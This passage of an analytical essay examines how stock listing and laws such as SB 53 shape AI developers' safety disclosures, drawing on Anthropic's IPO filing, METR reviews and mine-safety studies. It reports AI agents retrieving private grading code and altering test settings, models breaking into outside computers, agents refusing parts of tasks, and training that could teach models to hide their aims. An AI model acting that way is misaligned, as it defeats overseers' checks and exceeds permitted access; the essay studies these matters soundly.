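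Another part of the same episode fits the SEC's rule better. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. At a listed company, this would have been an unauthorized occurrence on its own systems, and managers would have had to decide whether it was material. The direct cost may have been small, but investors might have cared about what the incident implied for the company's security and its legal risks.

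The break-in is also a hard case under SB 53. It caused no known injury, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents deceived the company to get around its controls. Using an unapproved message board might count as such deception, and the exception for tests might not apply because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even then, reporting would be required only if OpenAI concluded that the behavior showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer judging its own model has an obvious reason to decide that it does not need to report.

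OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly within weeks at most, although no securities rule required it to. That disclosure led Anthropic, also a private company, to search its own records, which brought its own accidents to light. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI lists in 2027 and the lawsuit is still pending and material, its prospectus will probably have to describe it.

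### One training delay or two?

Investors also need to know about some safety decisions that weren't prompted by an accident. In the S-1 it published on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic did not name the model, give dates for the delay or say whether the delay changed the release schedule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported on the first day of trading that the final prospectus contained the same disclosure.

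On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Dario Amodei announced a pretraining delay of "at least six weeks, from November to January". He wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, and that no safety or security incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage.

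These are probably the same delay. Both concern pretraining a new frontier model, and protecting the weights is a main reason for both. Six weeks also fits the description "more than a month". If Anthropic had already decided by late October to move the start from November to January, it could have written in the S-1 that it had delayed the training.

But there could have been two delays. The S-1 disclosure, as reported, does not mention alignment, and its past tense would also fit an earlier model whose training had since begun. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that Amodei did not name the model either. Outsiders therefore cannot be certain that both statements refer to the same delay.

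Whether there was one delay or two matters to people who bought shares in the offering. If there was one, they could have read about it beforehand, and the essay added the dates, the second reason and the possibility of an extension if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. If there were two, Anthropic may have decided on the second before its registration took effect on November 18, since the training had been due to start that month. An investor could then argue that the S-1 should have disclosed both.

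The delay might matter financially. If Anthropic lost a fifth of its revenue for six weeks because a new model arrived late, that would cost it about $1.8 billion at October's rate of $80 billion a year. The actual loss could be smaller if, as Amodei wrote, continuing smaller-scale research made up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It could be larger if a competitor permanently won over customers during those weeks.

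The public and investors may value the same delay very differently. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Still, the delay is a counterexample to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

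### Other decisions in the same essay

The training delay received most of the attention, but Amodei also disclosed decisions that could affect revenue sooner. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and this had pushed back some launches. Amodei gave no date for the pause to end. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly describes the six-week training delay as a delay to a model's release.

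Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research, to alignment, security and related work. Anthropic's staff had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

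In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Shareholders might reasonably ask how much revenue it gave up and whether it will do so again. Amodei called the training delay "very substantial", but the passages quoted in press reports include no estimate of its cost.

### Did the delay require an 8-K?

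No item of Form 8-K specifically covers a decision to postpone training or hold back a model. Item 1.05 did not apply because, by Amodei's account, the delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic could have reported the delay under Item 8.01, a voluntary item for other events a company considers important.

Anthropic does not appear to have filed an 8-K about the delay. The reports by Johnson, Constantin, Rojas and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, all attribute the news to the essay, and none mentions an SEC filing. Reporters often overlook short filings, so this is not conclusive, but the SEC's public database, EDGAR, would show whether one exists.

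Anthropic did have a broader duty under the rules of its stock exchange. Nasdaq generally requires listed companies to promptly publish material information that could affect their share price. They can do this without an 8-K if the method satisfies Regulation FD. A public essay may be enough if investors know to look where it is published. Amodei published this one on a personal website. Nasdaq also lets companies temporarily withhold some information if publishing it early would harm their plans.

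Hong Kong law requires Zhipu and MiniMax to disclose inside information "as soon as reasonably practicable". Inside information is unpublished news likely to move their share prices significantly, and it isn't limited to a list of events like the one in Form 8-K. A long training delay at either company could easily qualify, because each depends on a small range of AI products.

Without another announcement, Anthropic's shareholders may not get a formal update until the 10-K due on March 31, 2027. By then, the postponed training should have been under way for at least two months, unless Anthropic extends the delay. Managers would have to discuss the delay's effects in that report if they expected them to be material. They would not have to explain which security or alignment standard the company failed to meet in November, or how it decided the model was safe enough to train in January.

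## Are private developers less open about safety than listed ones?

Listing affects what developers disclose about safety much less than what they disclose about their finances, nearly all of which a private developer can keep secret. Most laws that require developers to publish safety information apply to those that use a lot of computing power or earn a lot of revenue, whether or not they are listed. Developers also publish much of the most detailed safety information voluntarily, as Anthropic did while it was still private.

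### What a private company must publish about its finances

A US company that sells shares privately usually has to file Form D, a short notice, with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists the company's directors and top executives and gives the amount raised. It contains no accounts or risk factors, and the company can decline to give even a rough range for its revenue. Some companies avoid the form by using a different exemption from registration.

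A private company's employees may learn more about it than the public does. If the company pays its staff more than $10 million in shares or options within 12 months, the SEC's Rule 701 generally requires it to give them its financial statements and a description of the investment risks. The company can require employees to keep both confidential.

A private company must start filing full public reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who do not count as wealthy or professional investors. Google reached an earlier version of this limit before it listed in 2004, and its founders told investors that this had sped up their decision to go public. Congress loosened the limit in 2012, and employees who received their shares as pay no longer count towards it. A fund that pools many people's money normally counts as one shareholder. A developer worth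 hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore stay below the shareholder limit for years.

Fraud law still applies to private companies, as the charges against the founder of the shopping app Nate show. But investors in these companies cannot sue under Section 11, so they usually have to prove intent or extreme recklessness.

### OpenAI's document for investors

In March 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $10 billion on top of the $110 billion it had announced the month before. It gave prospective investors a document that CNBC saw and compared to an IPO prospectus. In a long section on risks, OpenAI warned that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off its supply of chips. It estimated its commitments for computing power at roughly $665 billion through 2030.

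OpenAI also told these investors about at least 14 lawsuits in California in which ChatGPT users or their families blamed its products for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". A large listed company can often leave such suits out of its section on legal proceedings, so OpenAI may have told its private investors more about these cases than a listed company would have had to tell its shareholders.

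The CNBC article mentions no warning about weapons or about losing control of a model. The OpenAI document may have contained one that the reporter left out, but outsiders cannot check because the company did not publish it. By contrast, anyone can read Anthropic's S-1 and compare its versions.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the document a standard legal-risk disclosure unrelated to an IPO and said that "similar language has been in place for years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. If so, OpenAI had been describing its risks to selected investors for years without publishing those descriptions.

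### Safety laws that apply with or without a listing

| Rule | Developers covered | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework |
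| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10^25 operations | Give regulators a full safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where necessary |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit of safety practices every year, starting in 2028 |

Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects its model weights. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Its report on a new frontier model must summarize the catastrophic risks it found and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed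 and why. No SEC rule specifically requires any of the information in these documents.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much as securities law prohibits them about investments. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the most extreme case, investors could claim about $93.5 billion over Anthropic's prospectus. A listing can therefore make a false statement about safety far more expensive, but only if the statement was material to investors and they lost money.

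Some developers fall outside these laws. SB 53 requires a published framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a private laboratory that trained an enormous model but sold nothing would not have to publish one, however dangerous the model was. The same threshold applies to listed companies. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, had revenue far below it in 2024.

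A separate California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, met the January 2026 deadline, as did Google. It adds that their summaries varied in depth and that xAI challenged the law in court. Developers' responses to the EU code also differed within each group. OpenAI signed all of it while private, but Meta, which has been listed since 2012, refused to sign.

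### Employees and the attorney general

SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. These protections apply at both private and listed developers.

When a company lists, its employees also gain protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic engineer who believed the company was deceiving investors about a test would now have this protection. It might not cover an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but believed Anthropic had described the danger honestly.

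Securities law can also protect employees of private companies. The SEC prohibits agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to it. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements did this.

OpenAI has another set of public duties because it began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure and prepare for a listing. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The agreement is public, so outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

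*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical campaign website, made such a check a year later. It found that the Foundation had appointed another director who did not sit on the company's board, as required, about six weeks before the deadline. But only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not sit on both boards. The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

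### What a public benefit corporation must report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about how well the company met the objectives, and an overall assessment. This duty applied to Anthropic while it was private and applies to OpenAI now, but it does not apply to Alphabet or Meta, which are ordinary corporations.

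The law requires the statement to report results, but the board chooses how to measure them. A developer could measure safety by the number of research papers it published or by the number of dangerous requests its models answered, and only the second would give readers much information about harm. Under Delaware law, the company also does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

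Anthropic has a public benefit report on its website. Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, writes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that its disclosures describe effort rather than results. He suggests that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the burdens its products impose on other people. Anthropic would have to explain in the statement who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time and authority to overrule the AI.

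Chakravorti, who compiled a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, compared the S-1 with it to show what the filing leaves out. The S-1 mentions overreliance on AI only once, and does not mention that people can lose their skills when they depend on it. The register gives the example of a doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on an algorithm. Chakravorti has an interest in promoting the register, but one would expect this gap in a filing about risks to the company.

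### What developers publish by choice

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, while the company was private. The report uses eight main claims to argue that misalignment risk is low, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known misalignment is unlikely to cause great harm. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as the models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can examine each claim separately, which is much harder with a general warning in a prospectus.

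Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic also described several of its own failures. In one case, models ran without the required safeguards against biological risks. In another, Claude agents refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

A third failure occurred during the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when the models' written reasoning accidentally affected their rewards in at least 2.7% of training episodes. Staff read a model's reasoning to learn what it is trying to do, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real aims. Anthropic said it aimed to reduce the figure to below 0.1%.

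*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists further disclosures, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Few investors would change their estimate of Anthropic's revenue after reading these disclosures, so Anthropic might not have to include them in its annual report. A safety researcher would learn more from the 2.7% figure than from another page of general warnings.

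Other voluntary documents are much less detailed. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a questionnaire created under an agreement between large democracies. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had tried to make its GPT-4o model misbehave before release. The report leaves out what they found, which is in the model's system card.

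Developers can also weaken a voluntary policy. Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, said the new document was weaker and had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts this criticism and Dario Amodei's reply that the company needed flexibility. If regulators can enforce only the weaker document, the stronger promises depend on Anthropic's willingness to keep them.

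### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Securities law does not require such a review for a prospectus, since auditors examine only the accounts.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July. But they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their conclusion becomes less reassuring as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

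The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot judge those examples.

Anthropic also had the right to remove parts of the review or stop its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing, and that its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known about it.

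Later METR reviews had different terms. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic could still remove confidential information. On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers had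 to take much of its reasoning on trust.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This appears to be the threshold for AI-accelerated progress that Anthropic discussed in its S-1. The review came out between Anthropic's two amendments on the subject, and investors who read it learned that Anthropic might have passed the threshold almost four months earlier.

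### How METR differs from a financial auditor

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

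There is some evidence that the evaluator METR can disagree with Anthropic in public. Anthropic argued in February that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Accounting firms are also paid by the companies they audit, but a listed company must have an audit every year and file an 8-K if it changes auditor. If Anthropic ended METR's access, no 8-K item would specifically require it to tell investors. The Illinois audits will be mandatory from 2028, which should make it harder for developers to avoid outside scrutiny.

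Even an independent auditor would lack agreed standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies make no standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accounting firm can keep its working papers private because outsiders know which rules it applied and what its opinion means. METR's conclusions depend much more on judgment, so the missing evidence matters more.

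METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might escape control. Two listed developers, Google and Meta, took part, as did Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both private. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Scores of listed and private developers

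Two projects have scored enough developers to allow a rough comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by Stanford researchers, measures how much companies disclose. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They gave each company one point for every indicator it satisfied out of 100, covering subjects such as training data, tests for risks and how people use the models.

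For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers wrote reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that took part could explain their practices or disclose something new, so a low transparency score may partly reflect a decision not to cooperate.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies from public documents and a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The scores are averages of their grades, with A counted as 4.0 and F as 0.

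The table gives each company's status when the projects scored it. Anthropic and xAI count as private because the Transparency Index appeared in December 2025 and the Safety Index's evidence cutoff was June 3, 2026, nine days before SpaceX's shares began trading. AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* lists most of the individual transparency scores.

| Company | Status when scored | Transparency Index (out of 100) | Safety Index |
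| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Listed | 95 | Not scored |
| Google | Listed | 41 | 2.01 (C) |
| Amazon | Listed | 39 | Not scored |
| Meta | Listed | 31 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Alibaba | Listed | 26 | 0.87 (D-) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed | Not scored | 0.88 (D-) |
| Writer | Private | 72 | Not scored |
| AI21 Labs | Private | 66 | Not scored |
| Anthropic | Private | 46 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Private | 35 | 2.28 (C) |
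| DeepSeek | Private | 32 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Private | 18 | 0.33 (F) |
| xAI | Private | 14 | 0.65 (F) |
| Midjourney | Private | 14 | Not scored |
| **Average, listed** | | **46.4** | **1.27** |
| **Average, private** | | **37.1** | **1.28** |

The five listed companies averaged 46.4 on transparency, higher than the private companies, but only because of IBM. Without IBM, their average falls to 34.3, below that of the private companies. The difference could easily be chance, since five companies picked at random from the 13 would average at least 46.4 about 26% of the time. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which often ask how a product works before they buy it. That may explain these scores better than listing does.

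Listed and private developers have almost identical average scores on the Safety Index, but the comparison depends on which companies count as listed. Counting Anthropic and xAI as listed would raise the listed average to 1.40 and lower the private average to 1.03. The two listed Chinese companies scored higher than DeepSeek, which is private, but private American companies averaged slightly higher than listed American ones.

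The Safety Index is only partly about openness, but its information-sharing area is closer to the question. In that area, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and no other developer received higher than a D+. Two of the three most open developers were therefore private, as were the two least open, DeepSeek and Mistral, which each received a D-.

Both projects also found similar failings in listed and private developers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google and Amazon, which are listed, disclosed no basic information about their models, such as size or design. Neither did OpenAI, Mistral, xAI or Midjourney, which are private. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as had Anthropic and OpenAI.

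Listed and private developers in these samples overlap in how open they are. The samples are far too small to detect a modest effect of listing, especially since the companies also differ in country, size, customers and their leaders' views on AI risk.

A better test would be to compare the same developer before and after it lists. Anthropic's and xAI's earlier scores provide a baseline, but new laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, only six weeks after Anthropic listed. If Anthropic's next scores rise, the laws could be the reason. Both laws should also cover OpenAI, which expects to stay private until sometime in 2027. If Anthropic became noticeably more open over the same months and OpenAI did not, that would be some evidence that listing made a difference.

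## Does a duty to disclose make companies safer?

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has been listed long enough to show whether disclosure duties change how a developer treats safety. The closest evidence comes from mining. US mine owners that file with the SEC have had to report their safety records to investors since 2010, and their mines seem to have become safer as a result. But other research on coal mines links stock-market listing itself to more deaths.

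### Mines before and after the rule

Congress ordered these disclosures a few months after the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's mine. They contained little new information, because federal inspectors already posted violations on a government website, usually within a day. The rule made owners repeat the serious violations in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs.

The disclosure rule covers only companies that file with the SEC. To measure its effect, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared about 2,700 of these companies' mines with about 23,500 other mines from 2002 to 2013 in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016). All the mines had the same safety laws and inspectors, so if only the SEC filers' mines improved when the rule began, the rule is the likely cause.

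Relative to the other mines, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11%. Injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence fell by 13%. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), also found fewer citations and injuries.

Minor citations fell too, which makes it less likely that inspectors had simply become more lenient, for example by recording serious violations as minor ones, which owners do not have to report. Listed and private companies had also reacted alike to a 2006 law that followed a similar disaster and applied to every mine. This suggests that public anger about the explosion did not affect listed companies more than private ones.

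As safety improved, coal miners at the affected companies produced 7.1% less per hour, which the researchers estimate raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. They do not claim to know whether the extra safety was worth that cost.

Repeating public facts in filings may have worked because few people had looked at them before. The inspectors' website was obscure and often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name, so investors had to work out which company owned it. The filings put a company's whole record in one place, and its top executives had to certify it every quarter.

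Investors also seem to have reacted. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved in the five days after inspectors ordered people out of a mine because of imminent danger. Once companies had to announce these orders on Form 8-K, prices fell by an average of 0.7%. That estimate is statistically weak, but mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much as before.

Developers already publish much of what they know about their models in system cards, so a duty to repeat it in filings might have a similar effect. Anthropic's shareholders could not outvote its founders, but each founder would lose about $140 million on paper if the shares fell by 0.7%.

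The mine rule applies even where mining is a small part of the business. Only a third of the 151 companies it covered were mainly miners. Berkshire Hathaway, a huge investment group, had to list two serious citations at a single site run by its brick company in 2014. Under an equivalent AI rule, Alphabet would have to disclose a failure of its Gemini models even if the failure was too small to matter to the group. Its investors might still ignore the news, since share prices generally reacted less to mine disclosures when the company's main business was not mining.

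Mining differs most from AI in who finds the problems. Federal inspectors must visit underground mines at least four times a year. An AI developer would mostly report problems it had found itself, and might search less thoroughly if it had to publish each one. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into outside computers only because it chose to search its own records.

### Listed owners and rare accidents

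*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) studied the effect of listing itself. It used data on 4,257 American coal mines to compare the safety records of the same mines under private and listed owners. This rules out many other explanations, such as differences in coal type or extraction method.

Under listed owners, citations for violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. Neither more dangerous violations nor injuries clearly changed, but deaths rose by about one a year for every ten mines, compared with an overall average of one a year for every 45 mines. Deaths are rare, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Miners also produced 13.2% more coal per hour.

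These findings are compatible with those of Christensen and colleagues, who measured what happened when companies already filing with the SEC had to report more. Listing may make mines more dangerous, while disclosure makes listed companies' mines safer than they would otherwise be. The two studies measure different outcomes, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

The worst fears about AI also concern rare events. A developer under financial pressure might reduce everyday failures, such as false answers, while accepting a greater chance of a disaster. The number of incidents could then fall even though the risk of a disaster had risen.

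Gilje and Wittry found the changes only in years when coal prices were falling. In such years, shareholders cannot easily tell bad luck from bad management, so managers may take risks to protect their results. Owners who run a company themselves know why profits fell. By that reasoning, Anthropic and SpaceX may behave more like private mine owners, because their founders still control them.

Less reassuringly, when the government moved inspectors' offices farther from some mines, violations increased only at those with listed owners. No US agency inspects AI developers the way the government inspects mines.

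### Pressure to meet forecasts

Listed companies also have to contend with analysts' forecasts of their quarterly profits. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed one forecast by a cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found more injuries at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider, a trade publication, used data for 2002–2011 to put the rates at about one injured worker in 24 in the first group and one in 27 in the second. Companies that only just reach a forecast may have strained to do so. Among these companies, injuries were more common at those that had cut optional spending, which can include safety training, or had increased employees' workloads.

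At an AI developer, the pressure would probably affect release dates more than safety budgets. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year. If a new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it three weeks earlier would add about $460 million to the quarter's revenue, or roughly $190 million after computing costs. Dismissing 300 safety staff at $1 million a year each would save only $75 million in the same quarter. A manager slightly short of a forecast would gain more by shortening the final tests than by cutting safety staff.

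The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often reject bidders with poor safety records. Market pressure seems to do less harm when accidents quickly become expensive for the company. But many victims of an AI accident would have no connection to the developer, and compensation might take years or never come.

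Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Managers at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. Analysts can ask questions that scattered small shareholders cannot, but these findings do not prove that analysts prevented injuries.

In June, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Anthropic nevertheless announced a training delay 11 days after its shares began trading. It had not yet reported quarterly results as a listed company, so it had not faced the kind of pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied.

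### Do investors notice new warnings?

Risk factors contain more than standard legal text. In the first years after the SEC began requiring them in annual reports in 2005, riskier companies disclosed more risks and wrote more about the kinds of risk they faced.

Investors may still overlook changes in companies' reports. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) compared companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Shares in companies that substantially changed their risk factors went on to do much worse than shares in companies that did not. An investor who had bet on the difference could have earned more than 22% a year. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, and fell only when the bad news reached investors in some other way.

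One of their examples concerns a safety problem. In February 2010, Baxter, a medical equipment company, warned in its annual report of "substantial additional charges" related to one of its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or food to patients. A year earlier it had written only of "additional charges". The new wording did not affect its share price. About two months later, newspapers reported stricter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares fell by more than 20%. Anyone who compared the two annual reports would have had an early sign of trouble.

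*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* offers some evidence of faster investor reactions. Companies that updated their risk factors in a 10-Q had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not.

Anthropic's filings also attract unusual attention. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times right after its release, but the press soon reported Anthropic's two amendments on AI-accelerated progress. A new sentence about AI in Alphabet's annual report could more easily go unnoticed.

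Even a well-informed investor may simply sell the shares, which does not fix the model. Disclosure can improve safety only if managers care about the share price, or if customers, staff or lawmakers act on what they read.

### Can the fear of lawsuits silence a developer?

Anthropic listed its public statements about the dangers of AI as a legal risk, writing that they "may be used against us in litigation", in a passage that Chakravorti quotes. After an accident, victims could quote a candid risk report to show that the company knew of the danger. Shareholders could search the same report for claims that turned out to be false. Publishing less would reduce both risks, since Rule 10b-5 does not cover pure silence and courts treat vague assurances more leniently than specific ones.

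Saying too little is also risky. Cohen and colleagues note that most shareholder class actions accuse companies of hiding bad news. They found that 86% of the changes in annual reports were negative in tone, and suggest that fear of such lawsuits may partly explain this. Liability may therefore lead companies to add warnings to their mandatory filings and shorten their voluntary reports. California's SB 53 sets a minimum for safety reports, but it does not require most of the detail in Anthropic's August risk report.

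Between July and September, after submitting its draft S-1, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models and several of its own safety failures. Since the listing, Amodei's essay has revealed the training delay and the pause in releases. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November report, but said this was to avoid helping competitors. These disclosures are some evidence against the fear that listing makes companies less open, though a company about to sell shares also has reason to look candid.

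Anthropic's next risk report will be a better test. The company published reports in February and August 2026, so another may appear in early 2027. The report's content will matter more than its length, particularly whether it still includes figures that a cautious lawyer would cut, such as the share of training episodes in which the models' written reasoning accidentally affected their rewards.

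### A statement for the public

Chakravorti's proposed "Public Risk Statement" would cover people a prospectus largely ignores. His examples include someone in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and a Kenyan content moderator whose traumatic job was to label toxic material. Anthropic could publish such a statement without waiting for the SEC, alongside the report that Delaware requires from public benefit corporations. Chakravorti argues that future investors should also want the statement, because the company may eventually have to pay for some of this harm.

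The main difficulty is deciding which harms to count. If a doctor loses skills by relying on Claude, the hospital may share the blame with Anthropic. A statement limited to harms clearly caused by Claude might be very short, but one covering every harm linked to AI would reveal little about Anthropic. Anthropic would decide which harms to include, with no agreed standard or auditor. It could at least build on the Delaware report, which Alphabet and Meta do not have.

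### Advice the SEC has not welcomed

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend more consistent disclosures about AI, according to its *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wants companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report how using it materially affects their operations and customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI, according to a source the committee cited.

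The recommendation mainly concerns companies that use AI, such as airlines and banks. It would not require Anthropic to report whether a model could help build a weapon. The part about boards could be more useful, because readers would learn whether any directors are responsible for overseeing how a developer deploys its models.

The committee's advice does not bind the SEC. Atkins, the SEC's chair, urged the agency to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". He also said that investors could rely on the "current principles-based rules", according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the rules should force companies to conform when industries use AI in different ways. The SEC's main proposals in 2026 would reduce disclosure.

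### An AI version of the mine rule

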